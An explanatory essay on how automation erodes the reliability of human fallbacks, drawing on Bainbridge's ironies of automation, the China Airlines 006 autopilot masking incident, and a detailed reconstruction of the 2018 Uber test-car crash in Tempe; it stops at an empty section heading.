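# How automation weakens the people meant to back it up

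## What a human fallback is and what it needs

Automation means that a device or system does, on its own, a task that a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it in nearly those terms. Autopilots hold aircraft at a set height and heading, controllers in chemical plants open and close valves, and driving systems steer cars and keep their distance from the traffic ahead. In many of these settings, a person stays on duty to watch the machine and, when something goes wrong, work out the problem and take over.

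A human fallback is the person the designers expect to notice when the automation has failed or reached its limit, and to take over. The handover is the moment when control passes from the automation to the person, with or without warning.

A human fallback does a different kind of job from the one the machine took over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described how the operator of an automated process plant monitors the system and, if it goes wrong, either calls someone more experienced or takes over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to decide between shutting down and recovering. An operator may go months without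 using these skills before needing both within a minute.

Designers may keep a person in an automated system because some modes of operation cost more to automate than the product is worth, as Bainbridge noted, or because the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in it. People can also be very good at solving problems that no designer foresaw, provided they are not short of time.

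### The person as a barrier

Safety engineers count the human fallback as a barrier, which is any technical or human measure that people rely on to stop a fault from becoming an accident. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) surveys competing definitions from several industries and proposes one broad enough to cover anything from a single human action to a large organisation with its equipment. But a barrier must act directly on the course of events, and anything that only affects how well it works is a "risk influencing factor". Under this definition, a pilot who levels the wings is a barrier, but the pilot's training is not.

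A human fallback is a barrier that somebody or something has to activate, unlike a firewall, which works just by being in place. Barriers that need activating depend on detection, diagnosis and action, in that order, and they fail if any one of these steps fails.

Regulators allow companies to formally count a human fallback as reducing risk. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, covers hazardous plants where a sensor triggers an alarm and an operator must respond. A company may claim that this arrangement cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, or by more if it meets a stricter standard. The guidance does not establish how reliable any particular operator is.

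That gap worries specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, McLeod and Randle (2017) reported the concerns of a British professional body for the field. Equipment that serves as a barrier typically has a written performance specification, but when the barrier is a person, companies rarely if ever specify in writing how well that person must perform. They also often expect more than people can do in the conditions they will face.

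### Driving automation levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the official vocabulary for dividing work between driver and car in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The document sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Three of these levels matter for the human fallback.

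| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial driving automation | The system | The driver, at all times | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional driving automation | The system, under set conditions | The system | The user, when the system asks or the car plainly breaks down |
| 4, high driving automation | The system, under set conditions | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop by itself |

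A Level 2 driver must supervise because the system may fail to recognise an obstacle and give no sign of it. A Level 3 driver may look away but must remain what SAE International calls receptive. The standard gives the example of someone who hears a telephone ring but was not necessarily monitoring it. When a Level 3 system has a fault or reaches a situation outside its limits, such as a crash scene blocking the road, it issues a request to intervene and in general keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some failures come without a request, such as a burst tyre, and the driver should then feel the car pull to one side and respond.

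These levels describe the roles that the manufacturer assigns. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. Likewise, a prototype feature that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it throughout, which in practice is the Level 2 driver's job.

Critics have concentrated on Level 3. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, pointed out that the driver is free of every driving task while the system is on, yet must take over in good time. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective*, objected that the terminology omits the human side of making that transition safely. The standard requires the request to take over to arrive early enough for an appropriate response, which rather assumes an answer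 to the hard question of how early that is. Still, the levels remain the common language. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found a mismatch between the taxonomy and what its users understand and need, but also that a clearly better one is hard to devise.

### Attention, knowledge and time

To detect, diagnose and act, a fallback needs attention, knowledge and time.

A human fallback must be paying attention before they can do anything else. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the driver of a partly automated car as mainly a monitor of automation, and people as poor monitors. Drivers stop paying attention unintentionally, when their minds wander, as well as through deliberate misuse. Cars usually check for attention by sensing whether the driver is handling the steering wheel. The agency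 judges this check inadequate; hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian after its safety driver had been looking away from the road.

A human fallback needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of how the machine works, what it can do and how it fails. The second is knowledge of what the machine is doing now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has lost track of the current situation is out of the loop, and will be slow to take over even with perfect general knowledge. General knowledge was missing when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering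 Characteristics Augmentation System) had pushed their noses down, and Boeing had not told the first crew that MCAS existed.

How much time a fallback has depends more on the process than on the person. If stopping is cheap and simple, Bainbridge advised letting the machine shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and intervene. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. She concluded that if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Aircraft are difficult because a crew cannot switch one off in the air. On Air France flight 447, over the Atlantic in June 2009, the autopilot disconnected without warning and the crew had roughly a minute to understand the situation before the aircraft stalled.

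When one need is not met, the others become harder to meet. A driver who looks up two seconds late loses two seconds of takeover time, which is the interval between the need to take control and the first action on the controls. The driver must then use part of the remaining time to find out where the other cars are. Each of these accidents therefore involves more than the one need it illustrates here.

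### Independence and three ways to lose it

Suppose someone who must not miss a train sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails on one morning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both clocks will fail on about one morning in ten thousand. But if both clocks plug into the same wall socket and every failure comes from a power cut, both will fail on one morning in a hundred, so the second clock gives no extra protection.

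Two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The clocks on the shared socket are not independent, because a power cut can silence both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail through one shared cause. The relevant measure for a human fallback is the conditional failure probability, the chance that the person fails given that the automation has already failed. The person's performance on an ordinary day may be a poor guide to this probability.

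Sklet notes that two influential sources, the chemical industry's guidance on protection layers and an international standard on electronic safety systems, make independence part of the definition of a protection layer. McLeod and Randle require the same of the elements that make up a barrier. In practice, the test for independence can be narrower than the principle. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article on Control.com, lists the conditions for counting an operator as an independent layer. Its "independence" condition is that the responding operator must not be the person who caused the problem. This rules out only one shared cause, so an operator can meet the condition and still depend heavily on the machine.

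This kind of dependence can arise when the same fault misleads both the machine and the person. If a tank's gauge is stuck at half full and supplies both the controller and the operator's screen, both get the same wrong reading. The automation can also hide a fault that the person might otherwise have seen. Bainbridge described how an automatic controller may compensate for a slow failure, holding the readings steady until the failure is beyond control. The person sees no trend beforehand and then has a much worse problem to solve.

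The person's and the machine's failures may not be independent even when they share no equipment, because the cases that the machine hands over can be hard for both. Heavy rain that blinds a car's camera also makes it hard for the driver to see. Designers automate what they know how to automate and, in Bainbridge's account, leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought about how to support them. A handover also tends to come when something is already wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual. But people and machines have different weaknesses, and a driver may instantly recognise a pedestrian whom the software has misclassified. In such cases the person does well where the machine does badly, which is better than independence. Whether a fallback adds much protection depends largely on which of these two kinds of case is more common, and that may differ between cars and aircraft.

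The remaining way is slower, because the machine's usual good performance gradually makes the person a worse backup. An operator who has seen a system run properly for a long time stops checking it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Skills that the operator no longer uses also begin to fade. The NTSB found complacency among drivers of partly automated cars and warned that it can affect the safety drivers of test vehicles too. This damage begins before any fault, perhaps years before, and a more reliable machine may cause more of it.

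The distinction matters because a second gauge on separate wiring deals with a misleading reading, but it won't help anyone see on a rainy night or keep their skills up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident reports are the best source on how a human fallback fails. Investigators recover data, interview survivors and can often reconstruct, second by second, what the machine did and what the person saw. Sklet points out that they already know the sequence of events, whereas an analyst assessing a new system must judge its barriers across many accidents that have not happened. But accident reports cannot give failure rates, because they leave out the times a person took over successfully. Records of recovered incidents fill part of that gap, though unevenly, since people report some kinds of error more readily than others, as Bainbridge warned.

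Safety assessments are another kind of evidence because they record what designers assumed about the person before anything went wrong. A reader can compare those assumptions with what people later did. McLeod and Randle, borrowing existing terms, call the first "work-as-imagined" and the second "work-as-done".

Experiments can establish causes. A researcher who randomly assigns people to a reliable or an unreliable system, and then makes both systems fail, can test whether reliability affects how people respond. But the conditions are artificial. Participants know they are in a study, and a crash in a simulator hurts nobody. Both facts could push results in either direction. The failure also has to happen within the session, although in real service it might happen once in several years, so participants probably seem more alert than they would be at work.

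Field studies follow people who use automation in their own cars or at their own jobs for weeks or months, so they can record habits that take longer to form than any laboratory session lasts. But researchers have little control over the conditions. Drivers decide when to switch a system on, and they may well choose easy roads and light traffic, where looking away is more tempting and less dangerous. If a study finds that drivers look at their phones more often with the system running, the cause may be either the system or the empty road.

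## Theory: why automation hands people the cases they handle worst

Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people might expect. Her main irony is that automating a process gives the operator a job that only someone already controlling the process by hand could do.

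### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers still need operators, even when they think operators are unreliable and want to remove them. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not automate, which are watching the automation and taking over from it. Designers also make mistakes, which Bainbridge counted as a major source of operating problems.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and complacency makes that unlikely. A classic way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, though people can write down numbers without taking them in.

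Watching is even harder when a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The computer works faster and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to overrule the computer.

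Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner. The swings also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot easily tell whether the system is misbehaving or the last correction was wrong.

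The former NTSB investigator Barry Strauch described a similar accident on a cruise ship in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). The captain and his deputy had entered unsuitable settings into the automatic steering and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship making odd turns and switched to manual steering, but he made the turns larger, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. He did not know about the settings, so missing information probably mattered at least as much as any lack of steering skill.

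Operators also have to use their knowledge of how the process works to retain it. People recall most easily what they recall often, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator in control also keeps track of the current state of the process, through predictions and unfinished plans rather than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over quickly must act without those predictions and plans.

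By then something has usually gone wrong, and the usual actions may not fix it. Training helps only partly, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the problem. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't possible. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

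The paper is an argument with a few small studies behind it, and Bainbridge did not estimate how much worse a fallback becomes.

### The selection effect

Bainbridge also wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. Even if the difficult parts stay as difficult as before, the person will fail at a larger share of what remains. Some invented numbers show how this selection effect works.

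Suppose a driver meets 1,000 hazards and mishandles ten of them, five from the ten hardest and five from the other 990. A new system then takes over the 990 and handles them all correctly, leaving the driver with the ten hardest.

| | Hazards left to the driver | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| With automation, skill unchanged | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| With automation, skill faded | 10 | 9 | 90% |

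In the second row, the driver is exactly as good as before and total failures have dropped from 10 to 5, even though the driver now fails at half of all handovers, compared with the old rate of 1%. Anyone who looked only at the handovers might wrongly conclude that automation had made the driver worse.

In the third row the driver really has got worse through lack of practice, and now fails at 9 of the 10 hard hazards. That makes 9 failures in total, compared with 10 before the system was installed. Automation prevented five failures at first and now prevents one. If the system also mishandled just one of its own 990 hazards, the total would be back to 10. In general, if the system mishandles *a* hazards and the driver fails at a proportion *p* of the 10 hard ones, the total is *a* + 10*p*, and the system reduces failures only while that is below 10.

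A safety assessor could underestimate the risk in this example by relying on the driver's earlier failure rate of 1%, which implies 0.1 failures in ten handovers. The true figure is 5 if the driver's skill is unchanged and 9 if it has faded, or 50 and 90 times as many. The assessor needs the conditional failure probability, the chance that the driver fails given a handover, which can't be read from the driver's ordinary record.

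All of this assumes that the hazards the machine cannot handle are also the hardest for the driver. If the machine instead handed over ten hazards easy for a person, a driver with unchanged skill would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing at each.

### Masking

Automation can also make a particular case harder than it would have been. When a controller compensates for a slowly growing fault, the operator can see the fault only in the size of the correction. Eventually the controller reaches the limit of the correction it can apply and can no longer fully offset the fault. If the controller then disconnects, or the operator disconnects it, the operator must immediately supply the whole correction.

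This happened on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 with 274 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later the engine lost power altogether. The stronger thrust on the left turned the aircraft to the right. Pilots correct for this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the roll controls on the wings, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left.

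| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still at about the limit | Level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For the first two and a half minutes after the engine trouble began, the wings stayed almost level. The heading changed by only about four degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the position of the control wheel showed that the problem was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly scan it.

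The captain was watching the airspeed and did not realise how far the aircraft had rolled when he disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, removing the leftward correction. He then turned it as much as 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control, which he did after it came out of cloud and he saw the horizon. The crew landed in San Francisco with a badly damaged aircraft and two seriously injured people.

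The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Investigators also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but concluded that the evidence did not support it. Boeing's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder and disengage the autopilot after an engine failure, and the captain did neither in time. Other crews had safely handled a loss of thrust in the same engine on two flights in the previous four days. The autopilot made the approaching loss of control much harder to notice, but a crew that followed its training could probably have avoided the dive.

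Accounts of this flight differ on whether the autopilot warned the crew. Strauch, who took part in the investigation, later wrote that it sounded an alert and disengaged itself. According to the official report, it stayed on for 67 seconds after reaching its limit, until the captain switched it off, and nothing alerted the crew that it had reached that limit.

In 1992 the NTSB warned of a related danger, in which a faulty autopilot rolls the aircraft so slowly that a crew on a long cruise may not react in time.

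### The out-of-the-loop account

An operator controlling something by hand compares its state with the desired state, corrects any difference and checks the result. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. Automation runs the loop and leaves the operator outside it. The engineer Mica Endsley has developed the best-known account of why this makes it hard for the operator to take back control. It centres on situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next.

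Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, describe three ways automation could reduce situation awareness. Operators may stop paying attention, because watching is tiring or because they trust the machine. Automation may change the feedback they receive. They may also shift from active to passive processing, so that they see the information but do not work with it. Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The results suggested that passive processing was the most likely cause of the low awareness, and people who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

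This suggests giving the operator a continuing part in the work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels of automation, where a person and a computer share a task that designers would traditionally have given to one of them. But sharing the task gives up some of the benefits of automating it. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

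The conundrum is about what happens once a person has to take over. Better automation should also make takeovers rarer, so the conundrum doesn't imply that it causes more accidents. In the driver example, if the system handled 999 hazards and the driver was certain to fail at the one left over, the driver would be useless as a fallback, but the total number of accidents would still be the lowest.

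Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years running realistic simulator studies of process control, reported that human factors models had been of little use in predicting how people performed. Their criticism is a good reason not to use the result of one navigation task to predict performance in a control room or a cockpit. But it covers a whole family of models, and it does not show that operators stay aware when automation takes over.

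### Norman's case for better feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted most of these observations but argued that the fault lay in poor feedback rather than in automation as such. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), published in a Royal Society journal in 1990, he asked readers to imagine two captains, one who gives control to an autopilot and one who gives it to a first officer flying by hand. Both captains are out of the loop. But if an engine slowly lost power, the first officer would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the captain would start looking for the reason. The autopilot on flight 006 made the same correction silently.

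Norman also described a case that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated. The first officer had noticed that the approach was too low and had said so. The captain didn't answer, but he hardly ever did, so the silence did not alarm the first officer. The first officer was out of the loop because another person gave him no feedback.

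Information can be available to operators without alerting them to a problem. On one flight with a fuel leak, the autopilot turned the control wheel to balance the aircraft, and the pilots noticed only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that a slowly turning wheel is a poor warning.

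According to Norman, designers leave out feedback because the machine works without it. He thought that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusually large correction. But nobody knew how to provide such feedback in general, for faults that designers had not anticipated, without overwhelming the crew with alarms. Existing automation was powerful enough to take over the work but not intelligent enough to communicate with the crew about it, and he wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more so. His view is largely compatible with the case for intermediate levels of automation, because he objected to machines that do a whole job silently until they no longer can, whereas Endsley and Kaber studied ways to share the job.

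Norman and Bainbridge hold similar views on masking, and both wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements and to fail obviously. A spoken warning at 10:13 would very likely have helped the captain of flight 006. But feedback cannot restore a skill that has faded, and it may not be enough to keep operators aware either if the main problem is that they process information passively. Bainbridge raised this possibility when she discussed research showing that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. An operator might learn very little about the process from a display so clear that it requires no thought.

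In a later essay on automated cars, Norman emphasized the supervisor's state of mind more. He recalled arguing in his paper that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people become complacent after seeing it work for hundreds or thousands of hours.

### People as a source of safety

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people mainly as a source of failure, as this section has so far. They argue that the field of human factors has compared people with machines since the 1940s, on terms that favour machines, and has therefore treated variation in how people work as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design or automation. In their view, systems mostly work because people vary what they do to handle conditions that designers did not foresee.

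Their clearest example comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods. Hospitals had introduced new equipment for monitoring heart-surgery patients, but anaesthetic teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure with its standard set-up. Before each operation, staff therefore spent a long time plugging in cables, labelling channels and rearranging the screen into what they came to call the "normal" screen. Anyone who saw only how well the equipment performed in use would have missed the work that made it usable.

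Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise the assumption that a machine can replace one part of a person's work and leave everything else unchanged. The assumption holds only if the parts do not affect each other. In the driver example, it implies that the situation in the second row of the table will never give way to the one in the third.

The objection is a useful reminder to count people's successes as well as their failures. A driver who fails at five of the ten hardest hazards also succeeds at five, and without the driver all ten would end badly. But Hollnagel and Dekker give examples of helpful variation without estimating how often variation helps or harms. The captain of flight 006 was also improvising when he turned the wheel the wrong way. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but those limits are hard to identify in advance. Their argument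 is strongest for everyday adaptations like those in the operating theatre, where people have time and know what the equipment is doing. In a sudden handover, people may have neither the time nor that knowledge.

### Which ironies remain

Strauch reviewed Bainbridge's paper more than three decades later and judged its ironies still unresolved. He reasoned that because nobody can guarantee a system free of unexpected faults, the public and regulators will keep demanding a human operator, who will face the problems Bainbridge described.

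Her remedies have had problems too. Alarms are meant to relieve people of watching, but they can be hard to interpret. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, control room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, and more than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. The supervisors they called in could not identify the problem either. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who does not practise would be no better able to take over. Another remedy, manual practice, depends on employers allowing it. The airline whose aircraft crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally.

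One irony Strauch added is that automation can hide the weakness of an operator who was never very good. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed flight examinations before passing, and typically let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The autopilot on that aircraft did not control airspeed, and he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Another irony is that experience of an error does not necessarily prevent it from happening again. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews relied on an automatic throttle to hold their speed during landing and failed to notice in time that it was not doing so. A third is that designers keep adding functions faster than companies train people to use them, so an operator can be fully qualified on a system without fully understanding it.

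Yet major airline accidents in the United States have become less frequent. Strauch noted that two or three a year were not uncommon when Bainbridge wrote, and that as of 2017 the most recent fatal one involving a jet was in 2013. He credited better procedures, oversight, training and equipment, including systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. These figures cannot show whether people have become better at taking over when automation fails, because accidents can become rarer even if people fail in a larger share of the remaining emergencies.

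## Accident investigation: the Uber test car and its inattentive safety driver

On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car. Her job resembled that of the plant operators Bainbridge described.

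The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further up the road from where Herzberg was crossing. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings. The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combined their readings to detect objects, classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predict where it would go.

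The software's prediction of an object's path depended heavily on how it classified the object. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had classified them continuously as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that the object had been moving across the road.

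| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Other, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Car is 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | |
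| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other, stationary and partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around is no longer possible; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking, with no alert |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
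| 0.02 | | Vasquez steers left, which switches the automation off; speed 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor failure or other fault during the trip, so it had none to warn the driver about.

### An emergency plan that depended on the driver

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing its braking more abruptly than a set limit. The car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

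When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver was supposed to take over if the danger was real. But the software gave the driver no signal that the second had begun, as the NTSB's final report states. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before that report, said the system did alert the driver.

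After the one-second delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within its permitted braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Vasquez therefore received no warning about Herzberg until the software had calculated that the car could not avoid hitting her within those limits.

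The system gave earlier warning of other events, sounding an alert before the car left its mapped route and when a fault made the automation disengage. A little over 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late.

A useful warning would have had to come earlier, while the software was repeatedly reclassifying an object ahead but not yet predicting a collision. An alert for every uncertain object might have sounded so often that drivers learned to ignore it. Norman asked for better feedback but left this problem unsolved.

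Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, a safeguard that did not depend on a person, during automated driving, mainly because it and Uber's system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Once Uber's software had failed to predict Herzberg's path, an attentive driver was the only effective protection left.

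Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators they routinely met real ones. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk, so the company had in effect left a common hazard to the driver.

### Where the driver was looking

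A camera facing Vasquez recorded the whole trip. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of that time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous loop. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began just before the radar detected Herzberg and lasted about five seconds.

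Streaming records showed a television programme playing continuously on Vasquez's account from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her around that time.

According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she had instead been looking at a staff messaging app on a work phone on her right knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The spot she was looking at was outside the camera's view, so the video does not show which phone it was, but in both accounts she was not watching the road.

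The NTSB also considered what an attentive driver could have done. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, depending on when she caught the driver's attention.

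These figures seem conservative. The agency appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the time left before impact, but a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed in the same time. By this calculation, a driver who braked as hard as the car allowed could have started braking about a second later and still stopped short of Herzberg. The calculation does not show how quickly a real driver would have noticed her.

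### How Uber built the job

The test route was an 11.2-mile loop. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had driven it 73 times in automated mode. Uber told its drivers to watch the road and the driving system, to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. They could drive for up to ten hours but had to take a break after at most four and a half.

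The hovering posture was meant to keep drivers vigilant and ready to act. It shortens the movement to the controls, but a driver can sit that way while looking at a phone.

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each car had two people in it. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat ideally called out obstacles and road signs, and the person beside them checked on a laptop that the system had detected each one. This gave the driver a reason to keep examining the road, the kind of active processing that Endsley and Kiris thought automation takes away. The second person could also spot a hazard, or object if the driver used a phone.

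Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017, after the tablet made it easier to record events. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, about five months before the crash. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Employees also remembered leaders urging them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, said solo drivers typically tested only more mature software. A driver working alone now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

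Uber could check whether its drivers were watching the road, because every car had an inward-facing camera. But managers rarely reviewed the video, usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation, and could not document how often they checked. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and her supervisor told them he never had. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

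Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. One of the dismissed drivers, Adam Caplinger, had reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car. Video showed him still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. Another, Flavio Beltran, had designed the office poster warning drivers not to pick up their phones. Both men said they would not have taken their photographs with a second person in the car. Losing their jobs gave them a reason to blame the company, but Caplinger's case suggests that drivers could underestimate how much they looked away.

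Drivers told Wired that it was easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. On the night of the crash, the car prompted Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some of the car drivers seemed poorly trained. He wrote that they had damaged cars nearly every other day in February, and he urged the company to put a second person back in each car and shrink the fleet. Miller was warning about the testing programme in general and did not predict this particular failure, but senior people at Uber had heard the case for restoring the second driver while they could still act on it.

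### Personal choice and predictable inattention

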